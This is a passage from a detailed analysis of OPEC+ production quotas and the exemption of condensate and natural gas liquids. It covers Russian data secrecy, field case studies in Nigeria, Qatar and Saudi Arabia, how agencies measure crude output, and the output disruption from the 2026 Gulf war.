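Since early 2023 the Russian government has banned the publication of monthly and quarterly data on oil, gas and condensate output. Interfax's *Russian govt extends prohibition on disclosing oil and gas production statistics* (2026) reports that the ban now runs until 1 April 2027. Rosstat, the national statistics service, was still publishing gas output in 2025, according to TASS's *Cabinet extends suspension of oil, gas statistics publication until April 1, 2026* (2025). Changes in gas output could indicate changes in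 condensate output, but the liquid yield varies too much between fields for anyone to derive a reliable figure from gas data.

Officials still announce an annual total for crude and condensate together, but they have revised the figure for 2025. On 25 December 2025 Novak, by then deputy prime minister, put the year's output at 516 million tonnes, according to Interfax's *Novak* (2025). Four weeks later he gave 512 million, and the economy ministry has since settled on 511.4 million, about 92,000 b/d below the first figure. Novak told reporters on 27 November that he expects around 494 million tonnes for 2026, according to TASS's *Russia’s oil production to reach around 494 mln metric tons in 2026* (2026).

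The best available way to estimate Russia's condensate output is to convert the official oil total to barrels and subtract an outside estimate of crude. The 2025 total is 10.23 million b/d at 7.3 barrels per tonne and 10.27 million at 7.33. The IEA put Russian output, excluding condensate, at 9.2 million b/d in 2025 and forecast 8.9 million for 2026, according to Aaj TV's *IEA's Russian oil output forecasts cut after Ukraine attacks* (2026). Earlier figures come from Novak, Argus and the consultancy Oxford Analytica.

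| Period | Crude and condensate (million b/d) | Crude (million b/d) | Condensate (million b/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 11.42 | 10.63 | 0.80 |
| November 2019 | 11.23 | 10.39 | 0.83 |
| November 2021 | 10.84 | 9.94 | 0.90 |
| Late 2024 | 10.2 | 9.17 | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 10.23 to 10.27 | 9.2 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| 2026, forecast | 9.88 to 9.92 | 8.9 | about 1.0 |

The condensate estimates for 2025 and 2026 are rough because each is a small difference between two large numbers. A 1 percent error in either number would change the estimate by about 10 percent. For September 2025, the IEA put Russian crude at 9.21 million b/d and OPEC put it at 9.321 million, according to Sweetcrude Reports. If that gap lasted all year, OPEC's figures would put 2025 condensate below 1 million b/d. For 2026 the error could go the other way, because the IEA's forecast dates from July and crude output has fallen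 since.

The calculation may also be partly circular. Rigzone's *Russia Sees Flat Oil Output This Year amid Ukraine Fightback* (2026) notes that condensate has historically been around 10 percent of Russian output. If the outside agencies estimate crude by taking 10 percent off the total, then subtracting their crude figure from the total only gives back the 10 percent they assumed.

On these figures, Russia's condensate output has grown by roughly 200,000 to 300,000 b/d since October 2018, about as much as the cut it promised in December 2019. If Novak's figure of 795,000 b/d for October 2018 came from a conversion factor near 7.33, the true volume was about 900,000 b/d and the growth was half as large. His claim that excluding condensate was not a loophole was more convincing in 2019, when the growth was 38,000 b/d and Russia still released monthly data.

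The exemption currently makes no practical difference to Russia. Vakulenko, a former strategy chief at Gazprom Neft now at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *Выгоды инерции* (2026) that Russia broadly kept to its quota except in 2022. Since late 2025 its output has fallen while its quota has risen. He attributes the drop that winter mainly to Ukrainian drone attacks on three of Lukoil's offshore platforms.

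OPEC put Russian crude output at 8.643 million b/d in September 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *ОПЕК* (2026), against a quota of 9.949 million. Adding 1.0 to 1.1 million b/d of condensate gives at most 9.74 million, still below the quota for crude alone. Crude output would have to recover by at least 200,000 b/d before a quota of the same size on crude and condensate together would restrain Russia.

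## Investing in liquids that are not counted

Nobody disputed that the new liquids from Russia's and Oman's gas fields were condensate. OPEC members had been adding such barrels for decades by developing fields whose liquids were exempt from the start. A country that does this doesn't have to argue about API gravity or baselines, but it does have to invest. Nigeria's Oso field cost about $1 billion. The country may also want the gas itself, so a rise in exempt liquids doesn't by itself show that the quota caused the investment.

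### How a quota changes the choice between projects

The invented country has a quota of 900,000 b/d and wells that can already pump 1,000,000 b/d. It can spend $1 billion on either a crude field or a gas field, and each would yield 100,000 b/d of liquids for 20 years. At an assumed $18 a barrel, those liquids would be worth $657 million a year before running costs and taxes, excluding any gas sales.

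While the quota holds, the crude field brings in nothing extra, because the country would have to idle another 100,000 b/d elsewhere. The condensate earns money from the first year. If the country expects the quota to last five years and discounts future income at 10 percent a year, the condensate is worth about $5.6 billion today and the crude about $3.1 billion. If it expects no quota, the two fields are worth the same.

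The crude field still returns three times its cost in the five-year case, so a country with enough money would develop both. The quota matters most when a government is short of money and has to choose. It gives condensate no advantage in a country that can't fill its quota or ignores it.

### Nigeria's Oso field

The Oso field, off southeast Nigeria, was discovered in 1967 but stayed undeveloped for more than 20 years. Mobil and the state oil company NNPC signed a project agreement on 12 May 1988, about two weeks after Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had raised at OPEC the question of how to define condensate. They awarded a $400 million construction contract in mid-1990, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *MOBIL, NNPC TO DEVELOP NIGERIAN FIELD* (1990), about eight months after OPEC had settled the definition. Mobil expected the first cargo by the end of 1992.

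The timing would fit an investor waiting for OPEC to confirm the exemption, but Nigeria had also improved its terms. From 1986 it guaranteed foreign operators a profit of $2 a barrel if they did more work (Vielvoye, *INDUSTRY PRESSES PROGRAM TO BOOST OIL AND GAS PRODUCTION IN NIGERIA*, 1990). Drilling increased across the industry, mostly for ordinary crude.

Oil & Gas Journal's *MOBIL-NNPC GETS FUNDS FOR NIGERIAN PROJECT* (1991) put the cost of the Oso project at $900 million, of which the partners had just borrowed $530 million. The World Bank's *Loan Agreement* (1991) provided $218 million for the project, which was to reach an initial peak of 100,000 b/d of condensate. Oil & Gas Journal's *EXPORTS SCHEDULED FROM MOBIL'S OSO FIELD OFF NIGERIA* (1992) put the total cost at $1 billion, of which the partners paid about 35 percent. Development banks, export-credit agencies and commercial banks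 supplied the rest.

A limit on Oso's condensate would not have reduced Nigeria's gas sales, so the usual defense of the exemption, that a cap on condensate would also cap gas, doesn't apply there. The partners planned to sell the condensate and pump the gas back underground, 300 million cubic feet a day from Oso and another 200 million from Mobil's nearby oil fields. A limit might still have done some harm, since the project also gave Mobil a use for nearly all the gas that came up with its oil.

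If quotas drove any gas-field project, Oso is a good candidate. Yet the World Bank's agreement doesn't mention OPEC or quotas, and none of the Oil & Gas Journal reports links the project to the exemption. Vielvoye notes that a quota was holding back Nigerian output, but gives the use of associated gas as Oso's aim. This is fairly weak evidence against a quota motive, because a loan contract sets out obligations rather than reasons, and a company has little to gain from saying publicly that its project gets around a quota.

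One clause suggests why lenders might have liked the exemption. It required NNPC to keep Oso producing enough to cover the project's debt payments. If condensate had counted toward the quota, every OPEC cut would have forced NNPC to choose between reducing output at Oso and reducing it by more at some other field. With condensate exempt, NNPC could make the cut elsewhere and still meet its obligation to the Bank.

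Mobil's other plans suggest that the quota was not its main motive for developing Oso. In 1991 it expected its Nigerian capacity to rise from 270,000 b/d to 525,000 by 1995. Oso accounted for 100,000 of that increase, so about 155,000 b/d was probably ordinary crude. Nigeria wanted to raise its total capacity from 1.8-1.9 million b/d to 2.4-2.5 million because it expected demand for OPEC's oil to grow. Investors who expected the quota to stay tight would be unlikely to have put so much money into crude.

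Nigeria didn't always keep to its quota either. It pumped close to its physical limit in the second half of 1989. Human Rights Watch puts crude output at 2.21 million b/d in the first nine months of 1997, against a quota of 1.865 million. Even if that figure included all of Oso's condensate, Nigeria was still more than 200,000 b/d over its quota.

By 1998 Oso was producing 110,000 b/d, slightly more than planned. That August Mobil started a plant to extract NGLs from Oso's gas and other associated gas, and expected it to reach 50,000 b/d within weeks, according to The Auto Channel's *Mobil's Oso NGL Project In Nigeria Begins Production* (1998). Together, the field and the plant would produce about 160,000 b/d of exempt liquids, equal to roughly 8 percent of Nigeria's crude quota for the year.

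### Qatar

Qatar is the clearest case of exempt liquids replacing crude. Its crude output peaked at around 860,000 b/d in early 2008 and fell to about 735,000 b/d by 2012, while its condensate exports reached about 500,000 b/d. MEES reports that the growth in condensate more than made up for the lost crude. It mentions condensate's exclusion from quotas as an advantage, but attributes the growth to Qatar's strategy of concentrating on gas, which it sold as liquefied natural gas (LNG), piped to neighbors, and turned into fuels and petrochemicals. Gas and its by-products were already earning Qatar more than crude.

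Some of the condensate was a byproduct of supplying gas to neighbors that were short of it. Dolphin Energy, which pipes Qatari gas to the UAE and Oman, was producing 97,000 b/d of condensate around 2009, according to The National. The pipeline existed to deliver the gas, and Dolphin would have had to remove the condensate anyway.

Qatar left OPEC on 1 January 2019. Its energy minister, Saad al-Kaabi, said it wanted to concentrate on gas. Its departure is a rough test of the quota's influence on investment, because Qatar no longer had a limit on its crude output and condensate lost the advantage of being exempt. Qatar kept investing in gas. EnterpriseAM's *Saudi Arabia is building its gas business at home* (2026) reports that QatarEnergy, the state company, aims to have 142 million tonnes a year of LNG capacity by 2030, although the war in the Gulf has damaged its plants and disrupted the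 schedule.

The test isn't very strong, since Qatar has far more gas than oil and its crude output was falling anyway. But if the exemption had been the main attraction, at least some investment would probably have shifted back to crude.

### The Gulf gas projects of 2009 and 2010

In 2009 the IEA forecast that gas projects would add about 2 million b/d of liquids capacity in OPEC countries by the end of 2010. The National's *OPEC to add 2m barrels gas production* compares this to adding another exporter nearly the size of Kuwait.

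| Country | Expected new liquids capacity (b/d) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 660,000 | Hawiyah gas field and a plant for gas from the Khursaniyah oil field |
| Qatar | 545,000 | six projects on the North Field |
| UAE | 340,000 | mostly the Habshan oil and gas development |
| Iran | 245,000 | three phases of South Pars |
| Nigeria | 175,000 | a gas and condensate project with Total |
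| Total | 1,965,000 | |

Although the projects coincided with OPEC's reductions in crude output, governments had approved them well beforehand, so members were not using them to make up for the cuts. Almost all had been delayed by engineering problems and a shortage of skilled workers. They went ahead in a weak market partly because costs had fallen and partly because power stations, desalination plants and heavy industry were short of gas.

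The IEA also stressed that aging oil fields needed gas injection. Iran, for example, wanted gas from South Pars to get more oil out of its Aghajari field. A government that mainly wanted to escape the crude quota would have had little reason to spend money on producing more crude.

Some of the 2 million b/d also depended on the quota. The Khursaniyah plant processed gas that came up with crude, so if Saudi Arabia cut output from that field to meet its quota, the plant would receive less gas and produce fewer liquids. Only gas fields such as South Pars could keep adding liquids while their owners cut crude.

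### Saudi Arabia's Jafurah field

Jafurah is Saudi Arabia's biggest new gas field. Aramco began producing 450 million cubic feet of gas a day there in December 2025, according to The Energy Year's *Saudi Aramco brings giant Jafurah gas project on stream*. The company planned to reach 650 million by the end of 2026 and start a second phase in 2027. Two contracts for gas-processing plants are worth $1.6 billion and $2.3 billion, and Aramco is spending another $8.8 billion on pipelines to carry gas from Jafurah and other projects. Arab News' *Aramco’s Q3 net profit jumps 34.5% to $36.3bn* reports that work on the second phase continued in the third quarter of 2026, despite the war.

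Aramco wants the field to produce 2 billion cubic feet a day of gas for sale, 420 million cubic feet a day of ethane, and about 630,000 b/d of condensate and other NGLs by 2030. If liquids output rises in proportion to gas output, the field started at roughly 140,000 b/d and would reach about 205,000 b/d at the end of 2026. These figures are guesses, since the yield varies between wells and new plants often take time to reach full recovery.

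Domestic demand explains most of the Jafurah project. Saudi power stations generated about 150 terawatt-hours (TWh) from oil in 2025, and the IEA expects demand for gas in power generation to grow by more than 40 percent by 2030. Modern gas plants turn up to 60 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, compared with about 30 percent for plants that burn crude. They could generate about 128 TWh a year from Jafurah's 2 billion cubic feet a day, which contains about 214 TWh of heat a year. Even if all of Jafurah's gas went to power stations, it could not quite replace the oil, as Anne-Sophie Corbeau of Columbia University told EnterpriseAM.

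The quota may encourage investment in Jafurah more by making it worthwhile to replace crude burned at home than by exempting the field's liquids. Aramco expects the new gas to free about 500,000 b/d of crude for export at its peak. Because quotas apply to output, exporting that crude instead of burning it in power stations doesn't change the kingdom's conformity. Aramco says it can pump 12 million b/d, about 1.5 million more than the quota, according to Rigzone's *Aramco Plans to Boost Oil Export Capacity* (2026). Without a quota, it could burn crude at home and pump more for export, so each barrel burned would cost little more than its production cost. When the quota is binding, each barrel burned is one that Saudi Arabia can't export.

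Jafurah could therefore add more than 1.1 million b/d of oil and gas liquids to the market without raising the crude production that counts toward the quota. Of this, 630,000 b/d would be exempt liquids and 500,000 b/d would be crude that Saudi Arabia used to burn. A limit on total liquids would cover only the 630,000 b/d. To cover the rest, OPEC+ would have to limit exports.

Fields like Jafurah also make quotas easier to obey. Saudi Arabia used to depend heavily on gas that came up with its crude, so cutting crude output also reduced the fuel for its power stations. Kate Dourian of the Energy Institute told EnterpriseAM that separate gas fields have made the kingdom's gas supply less dependent on crude output, and that they limited the damage to domestic gas supply when it curtailed oil output in 2026.

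Aramco has also kept investing in oil that counts toward the quota. In October 2026 it started a facility at the Zuluf field that can process up to 600,000 b/d of crude, nearly as much as the liquids it expects from Jafurah in 2030. Some of this may replace output from declining fields, but the company hasn't moved all of its spending to exempt liquids. The war makes it hard to infer more from current output. Aramco's total liquids production fell 28 percent in the second quarter, to 7.57 million b/d, so for now blocked exports limit its output far more than the quota does.

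### Whether the quotas caused the growth

If the exemption were the main cause, these liquids should grow faster where they are exempt. Some comparison is possible because the United States had no production quota during its shale boom, and Russia and Oman had to count condensate until the end of 2019. The figures come from Pyziur for the United States, the energy ministry and Oxford Analytica for Russia, the regulator for Nigeria, Argus and MEES for Oman, and MEES for OPEC.

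| Producer and period | Was condensate under a quota? | Change in output (b/d) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2006-2014 | no quota on any oil | almost 500,000 to 1,080,000 | 10% |
| Oman, October 2018 to October 2019 | yes | 113,000 to 157,000 | 39% |
| Oman, 2019-2024 | no, from 2020 | 130,000 to 234,000 | 12% |
| Russia, October 2018 to November 2019 | yes | 795,000 to 833,000 | 4% |
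| Russia, November 2019 to November 2021 | no | 833,000 to about 900,000 | 4% |
| OPEC, condensate and other non-crude liquids, 2020-2024 | no | 5,120,000 to 5,470,000 | 2% |
| Nigeria, December 2020 to November 2025 | no | 348,000 to 196,000 | −11% |

Exempt status doesn't predict growth in this table. Condensate output doubled in the United States, which had no quota, because companies were drilling for shale oil and gas. Oman's condensate output grew by 39 percent in a year when condensate still counted toward its limit. It grew by about 45 percent in 2020, the first year of the exemption, but by only about 5 percent a year from then to 2024. S&P Global (2024) described Oman's record condensate output in 2023 as a by-product of its growing gas sector. OPEC's exempt liquids grew slowly in the years when OPEC+ made some of its deepest crude cuts.

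The table can't rule out an effect, though. Gas projects take years to build, so Oman's growth in 2019 and 2020 came mostly from decisions made before the exemption, although the exemption may have let Oman run its new fields harder in 2020. The exemption's influence on new decisions may only be appearing now. Countries also differ in geology and in what they earn from gas. A proper statistical test would use the dates when governments approved projects, rather than later output, to check whether approvals shifted toward gas fields when quotas were tight, after allowing for gas demand, prices and the taxes on each type of field.

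Statements of motive are easiest to find in Nigeria, where output has fallen. Lokpobiri, the oil minister, said in early 2025 that his plan to raise output through condensate would not "offend anybody", according to MNI's *Nigeria Output Aims to Remain Under OPEC Quota with Condensate Increase*. A few months later he told S&P Global that "we don't want to flout the OPEC quota". The remarks show that he valued condensate's exemption from the quota, but he may have chosen the plan for other reasons and then cited the exemption to reassure OPEC.

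His government's interest in separate pipelines and tanks is better evidence. Argus' *Nigeria cuts oil theft, upbeat on output growth plan* reports that Nigeria was considering infrastructure to reduce the mixing of condensate with crude, and wanted to sell more of its output as condensate. Keeping the two separate wouldn't produce more oil. It could raise the price of some streams, but Agbami and Akpo sold for almost the same price under different labels, so the main benefit would probably be that less of Nigeria's output counted as crude.

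The evidence suggests that most of the gas projects were built to meet demand for gas, and that the exemption removed an obstacle. That could still matter a great deal. Around 2009 the American company ConocoPhillips won a place in Abu Dhabi's $10 billion Shah gas project, which it later left, by offering to hand over the gas for free and recover its costs from condensate and other NGLs. If those liquids had counted, Abu Dhabi would have had to shut in a barrel of its own crude for each barrel the company sold, so the gas would no longer have been free. But two companies from Sharjah, Crescent and Dana Gas, accepted much the same bargain in Iraqi Kurdistan, supplying free gas to power stations and earning their first revenue from the liquids, even though Iraq had no OPEC quota at the time.

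## Measuring the difference between counted and total output

Exempt liquids from gas fields such as Jafurah are only one reason a country can produce more than its quota. It may also have a field whose oil some observers call crude and others condensate, or it may pump more crude than it agreed to. A single figure for the excess can combine all three, although only the extra crude clearly breaks the agreement.

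### Dividing up one country's output

A member's total liquids are the sum of four amounts:

total liquids = output inside the quota + crude above the quota + disputed streams + agreed exempt liquids

Suppose the invented country, with its quota of 900,000 b/d, pumps 930,000 b/d of undisputed crude, 50,000 b/d from a field whose classification is disputed, and 200,000 b/d of liquids that everyone agrees are exempt. Its total output is 1,180,000 b/d, which is 280,000 b/d above its quota. It has overproduced by 30,000 b/d if the disputed field's output is exempt, or by 80,000 b/d if that output is crude. The other 200,000 b/d breaks no rule.

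Even if disputed oil is crude, some or all of it may fit within the quota. If the country pumped only 880,000 b/d of undisputed crude, the first 20,000 b/d from the disputed field would fit within the quota, and only the remaining 30,000 b/d could exceed it.

February 2026 is the most recent normal month to use as a real example, because the war in the Gulf began on its last day. The UAE was still a member, with a quota of about 3.40 million b/d after the extra cuts it owed for earlier overproduction. In its March report, OPEC (2026) put UAE crude output at 3.419 million b/d, the average of secondary sources. The country has no publicly disputed stream like Nigeria's Agbami. The IEA puts the UAE's condensate and NGL capacity at roughly 1.1 million b/d, according to EnergyNow (2026).

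| Part of UAE output, February 2026 | b/d |
|---|---|
| Output inside the quota | 3,400,000 |
| Crude above the quota | about 20,000 |
| Disputed streams | none known |
| Agreed exempt liquids | up to 1,100,000 |
| Total liquids | up to 4,520,000 |

Almost a quarter of the UAE's liquids were exempt from its quota, and the exempt volume was more than 50 times the country's overproduction. Actual exempt output was probably somewhat lower, since the 1.1 million b/d figure is for capacity.

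The overproduction figure is much less certain. The UAE told OPEC that it had pumped 3.390 million b/d, slightly below its quota. The IEA estimated 3.64 million b/d, about 230,000 b/d above the quota.

### Who measures crude output

OPEC's monthly report has two tables of members' crude output. One, headed "direct communication", contains governments' own figures. The other contains the secondary sources' average. OPEC can't give a total for the first table because Iran and Gabon send no figures.

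Governments with quotas have a reason to report less than they pump, and some of the 2025 averages are consistent with this. Iraq reported 236,000 b/d less than the secondary sources estimated, while Venezuela and Libya, which have no quotas, reported 144,000 and 76,000 b/d more. But Nigeria also reported 57,000 b/d less than the secondary sources estimated, even though its officials wanted to show that they could fill the quota. Honest differences over what to measure, and where, probably explain some of the gaps.

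The IEA's estimates differ from both. These are the February 2026 figures for seven countries, in millions of b/d, with the quotas as the IEA calculates them after compensation cuts:

| Country | Quota | Own report | Secondary sources | IEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 10.10 | 10.11 | 10.11 | 10.40 |
| Iraq | 4.16 | 4.14 | 4.19 | 4.50 |
| UAE | 3.40 | 3.39 | 3.42 | 3.64 |
| Kuwait | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.54 |
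| Nigeria | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 1.44 |
| Kazakhstan | 0.97 | not in OPEC's table | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Russia | 9.57 | not in OPEC's table | 9.18 | 8.55 |

Saudi Arabia, Iraq and the UAE together exceeded their quotas by 50,000 b/d according to OPEC and by 870,000 b/d according to the IEA. Yet the two sources agree fairly well on the total for the eight countries that were then adjusting their cuts together. The eight were 189,000 b/d above plan by OPEC's count, according to TASS (2026), and the IEA's figures add up to about 260,000 b/d. This agreement is mostly luck, because the IEA's much lower estimate for Russia offsets its higher estimates for the Gulf. The group total therefore makes the measurements look better than they are.

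Outsiders can't check output at the wells, but they can track exports by ship. Kemp explains that tankers must continuously broadcast their position, speed and draught (how deep they sit in the water), which analysts combine with port records to estimate cargoes. To estimate output, they then add what the country refined or burned at home and any change in its storage. This method has become less reliable in 2026 because some tankers have reportedly crossed the Strait of Hormuz with their signals switched off to avoid attack (Shafaq News, *IEA forecasts global oil surplus in late 2026*, 2026). For October, the IEA estimated Iraqi crude output at 4.6 million b/d, about 170,000 above Iraq's quota, while the secondary sources' estimate of 4.49 million was about 60,000 above it.

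Storage matters most for Saudi Arabia. A footnote in OPEC's March report gives the kingdom's February production as 10.882 million b/d, but its "supply to the market" as 10.111 million. OPEC printed the supply figure in the table, and the secondary sources' average almost equals it. Saudi Arabia exceeded its quota by about 7,000 b/d measured by supply, but by about 780,000 b/d measured by production. The difference between production and supply comes to almost 22 million barrels over the month, which presumably went into storage as the kingdom prepared for the war.

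The same thing happened in October. Saudi Arabia reported producing 10.563 million b/d (MarineLink, *OPEC+ Oil Production Rises in October, Nearing Pre-Iran War Rates*, 2026), 85,000 above its quota, but supplying only 9.20 million (The Tribune, *OPEC+ oil output rises 2.04 million barrels per day in Oct*, 2026), almost 1.3 million below it. The quota nominally limits output, but in practice OPEC compares it with something closer to sales. This is less of a loophole than the condensate exemption, because the stored crude should count when the kingdom sells it.

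### How OPEC chose its secondary sources

On 30 March 2022 a technical committee of OPEC+ delegates stopped using the IEA's figures to check whether members were meeting their quotas. The next day OPEC's ministers replaced the agency with two consultancies, Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy. This change also removed the IEA's data from the averages in OPEC's monthly report. The official statement, quoted by MEES, gave no reason.

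Delegates and unnamed sources gave several reasons for OPEC+ dropping the IEA's data. Some told S&P Global that an anti-fossil-fuel bias had tainted the data. They pointed to the agency's "net-zero roadmap", which said that investment in new oil and gas projects should stop if the world was to contain climate change. They also resented calls by its director, Fatih Birol, for OPEC+ to pump more. A source told Argus Media's *IEA hits back after its data are ditched by Opec+* (2022) that the IEA had "compromised their technical analysis to fit their narrative". The source cited how often the IEA revised its reports and how far it differed from other agencies.

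Reuters, in an article carried by Hart Energy, reported that Saudi Arabia had driven the decision out of concern about US influence on the agency, whose biggest funder is the United States. The discussion lasted more than six hours and ended unanimously. Its sources cited two examples:

- In February 2022 the IEA had raised its estimate of world demand by nearly 800,000 b/d, after reassessing petrochemical use in China and Saudi Arabia back to 2007. This made the market look tighter and strengthened the case for OPEC to pump more.
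- The IEA had said that sanctions could cut Russian output by 3 million b/d from April. By early April output had fallen by less than 1 million.

The second complaint had some merit, though the trading houses Vitol and Trafigura had made similar forecasts about Russian exports. The IEA answered that political considerations had never affected its assessments. Neither example concerns the estimates of each member's crude production that OPEC used the agency for, though the remark about straying from other agencies might. The ministers seem to have been punishing the IEA for its forecasts and advice more than correcting a fault in its output data.

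Dropping the IEA, one of six sources, in 2022 also changed the averages only a little. Reuters called the decision largely symbolic, and arithmetic on the February 2026 figures supports this. OPEC+ now uses eight sources. If it added the IEA as a ninth, with equal weight, the UAE's average would rise from 3.419 to 3.444 million b/d and its overproduction from 18,000 to about 43,000 b/d. Iraq's overproduction would rise from 25,000 to about 60,000 b/d. Overproduction would more than double in both countries but remain far below the level in the IEA's own figures. The 2022 change also removed one of the sources that had counted Agbami as condensate.

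OPEC+ changed the list again in February 2025, replacing Rystad and the US government's EIA with the data firms Kpler, OilX and ESAI. An OPEC+ source told Reuters that the reason was not political and that the EIA had failed to communicate the information required (Cyprus Mail, 2025), though Donald Trump had just returned to the White House and was calling on OPEC to lower prices. Argus Media lists the other five sources as Argus, Wood Mackenzie, Energy Intelligence, S&P Global Platts and IHS Markit.

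All eight sources are now private companies, and S&P Global owns both Platts and IHS Markit, so one firm supplies a quarter of the average. OPEC publishes only the average, so an outsider has to ask each source whether it counts a disputed stream as crude. The IEA responded to its removal by publishing its monthly OPEC+ figures for free, so anyone can make the comparison above.

### What the agencies include in total liquids

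Exempt liquids are harder to measure than crude, partly because no one checks them against a limit. OPEC's monthly report gives a total for "NGLs and non-conventional liquids" but doesn't break it down by country. Besides condensate and NGLs, this category includes some liquids that don't come out of a well as liquids, such as diesel made from natural gas, so it slightly overstates what this reference calls exempt liquids.

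The IEA's monthly OPEC+ table covers crude, and its estimates for Russia exclude condensate. But the world oil balance chart in its April 2026 report combines condensate with crude and shows only NGLs separately. Using the NGLs in that chart as the measure of supply not counted toward quotas would therefore miss all the condensate.

The EIA's total is the widest. The total in its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) includes crude, lease condensate, liquids from gas plants, "other liquids" and refinery processing gain, which is the volume added when refineries turn crude into less dense products. No field produces this gain, so subtracting a country's quota from the EIA's total overstates the exempt liquids.

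Even the crude figures differ. For OPEC's output in 2025, the secondary sources' average is 27.58 million b/d, MEES (2026) gives 27.74 million, and EIA's *UAE’s exit from OPEC+ reduced the group’s share of crude oil production* (2026) gives 28.0 million. The estimators apparently disagree about how much crude some members pumped. The EIA normally counts lease condensate as crude, but that probably doesn't explain the differences, because its figure for Saudi Arabia, 9.3 million b/d, is lower than the secondary sources' 9.47 million, while its figure for the UAE is about 260,000 b/d higher than theirs.

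The lowest and highest estimates differ by about 420,000 b/d, while OPEC's exempt liquids grew by only 130,000 b/d in 2025. Any one year's change in the ratio of exempt liquids to crude is therefore well within the error, and only changes over many years are informative.

### The record since 1980

The long-run growth in OPEC's NGL output is too large for measurement error to explain. Between 1980 and 2016, OPEC's crude output rose by 31 percent, while its NGL output almost sextupled. NGLs accounted for 4.8 million b/d, or 38 percent, of the 12.7 million b/d that members added over that period.

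The growth was probably fastest in the early years of the quotas. The OPEC Secretariat's estimate of 1.9 million b/d for late 1989 implies growth of about 7 percent a year in the 1980s and about 4 percent a year from then until 2016. This doesn't show that quotas caused the growth, because members were also starting to collect gas that they had previously burned off at the well, and the first plants raised a small total by a large percentage.

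| Year | Crude (million b/d) | Exempt liquids (million b/d) | Exempt share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 25.4 | 1.0 | 4% |
| 2016 | 33.3 | 5.8 | 15% |
| 2024, as published in 2025 | 26.6 | 5.47 | 17% |
| 2024, as revised by March 2026 | 26.6 | 5.77 | 18% |
| 2025 | 27.6 | 5.90 | 18% |

The figures for 1980 and 2016 are Kemp's. The unrevised figure for 2024 and the 2020 figure of 5.12 million b/d are from MEES, which used OPEC data. The revised 2024 figure is the 2025 figure of 5.90 million b/d minus that year's increase of 0.13 million, both from OPEC's March 2026 report.

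Joining the old and revised series overstates growth. The revision added 300,000 b/d to the 2024 figure, nearly as much as the 350,000 b/d by which the old series grew between 2020 and 2024. Comparing the old figure for 2024 with the new one for 2025 gives growth of 8 percent in a year, while OPEC reports about 2 percent.

The exempt share also rose from 15 percent in 2016 to 18 percent in 2024, although by the revised figure members produced about 5.8 million b/d of exempt liquids in both years. The share rose because crude output fell by 6.7 million b/d through cuts, sanctions, declining fields and members leaving. When OPEC+ began restoring output in 2025, crude grew faster than exempt liquids and the share fell slightly.

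OPEC+ produced an average of 8.63 million b/d of exempt liquids and 41.93 million b/d of crude in 2025, so exempt liquids made up about 17 percent of the combined total. In March 2026, OPEC forecast that exempt liquids would average 6.05 million b/d in 2026 for its own members and 8.77 million b/d for OPEC+ as a whole.

### Departures and the war of 2026

Both of the large Gulf producers that have left OPEC produced a lot of exempt liquids. Qatar, which was exporting about 500,000 b/d of condensate by 2012, is included in the 2016 figure but not the 2024 one, so output grew among the countries that stayed even though the total was flat.

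The UAE's departure will have the same effect. Without the UAE, OPEC's crude output in 2025 would have been 24.4 million b/d. Assuming the UAE's condensate and NGL plants ran at full capacity, the remaining members' exempt liquids would have been 4.8 million b/d, 19 percent less than the published total. The exempt share would have dropped from nearly 18 percent to about 16 percent with no change in actual production. The EIA calculates that OPEC's share of world crude in 2025 would have been 31 percent instead of 35 percent.

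OPEC has not yet made this adjustment in its headline number. Its total of 41.23 million b/d of OPEC+ crude for October 2026 still includes the UAE, according to allAfrica, as well as Mexico. The two countries together produced 4.9 million b/d in February. The UAE, Mexico, Iran, Libya and Venezuela, none of which is now bound by a quota, accounted for about 24 percent of February's total, so the headline total can't be compared with the sum of the quotas.

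The war distorted both parts of total liquids, and the breakdown into quota, excess and exempt output stopped being informative for most Gulf members. In March 2026 the nine OPEC members with quotas pumped 15.5 million b/d of crude against a planned 22.8 million, according to Interfax (2026). Iraq was 2.2 million b/d below its plan and the UAE 1.3 million, but neither was holding back oil to comply with the agreement. Kazakhstan, which exports by other routes, was 780,000 b/d above its permitted level in the same month.

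Exempt liquids fell too, since condensate and propane need tankers as much as crude does. The IEA's March report estimated that producers in the region, including Qatar, had shut in at least 8 million b/d of crude and another 2 million of condensate and NGLs. In OPEC+ alone, production of all liquids fell by 9.4 million b/d in March to 42.4 million, and crude fell by 8.13 million to 35.24 million, according to IEA totals reported by TASS (2026). The group's output of liquids other than crude therefore fell by about 1.3 million b/d.

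| OPEC+ output, IEA figures (million b/d) | February 2026 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 43.37 | 35.24 | −19% |
| Other liquids | 8.43 | 7.16 | −15% |
| All liquids | 51.80 | 42.40 | −18% |

OPEC's forecasts were slow to reflect this. In June it still expected the group's NGLs and non-conventional liquids to average 8.8 million b/d in 2026, according to the *Policy and Economic Report* (2026) of FIPI, the Indian petroleum industry's federation. After a drop like March's, output would have had to average about 9 million b/d for the rest of the year to reach that figure, more than OPEC forecast even for 2027. But the disruption continued, and OPEC+ crude averaged only 34.29 million b/d in the second quarter. Output of NGLs and non-conventional liquids for 2026 will probably average well below 8.8 million b/d.

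Crude has recovered faster since then. In October it was back to 97 percent of February's level, while Gulf exports of refined products and liquefied petroleum gas (propane and butane, which are NGLs) were still at roughly half of pre-war levels, according to WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026). If output of those liquids has lagged as exports have, exempt liquids are now a smaller share of the group's total than before the war. Their output will then grow quickly as the Gulf's gas plants and shipping recover, and in a chart that starts in 2026 that recovery will look like a surge in uncounted production.

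## Whether uncounted liquids weaken the quotas

OPEC+ cuts crude output to support the price, and exempt liquids weaken the cuts only to the extent that buyers use them in place of crude. Condensate that a refinery runs instead of crude offsets the cuts barrel for barrel, while ethane that goes to a chemical plant designed for it offsets very little.

### Which exempt liquids replace crude

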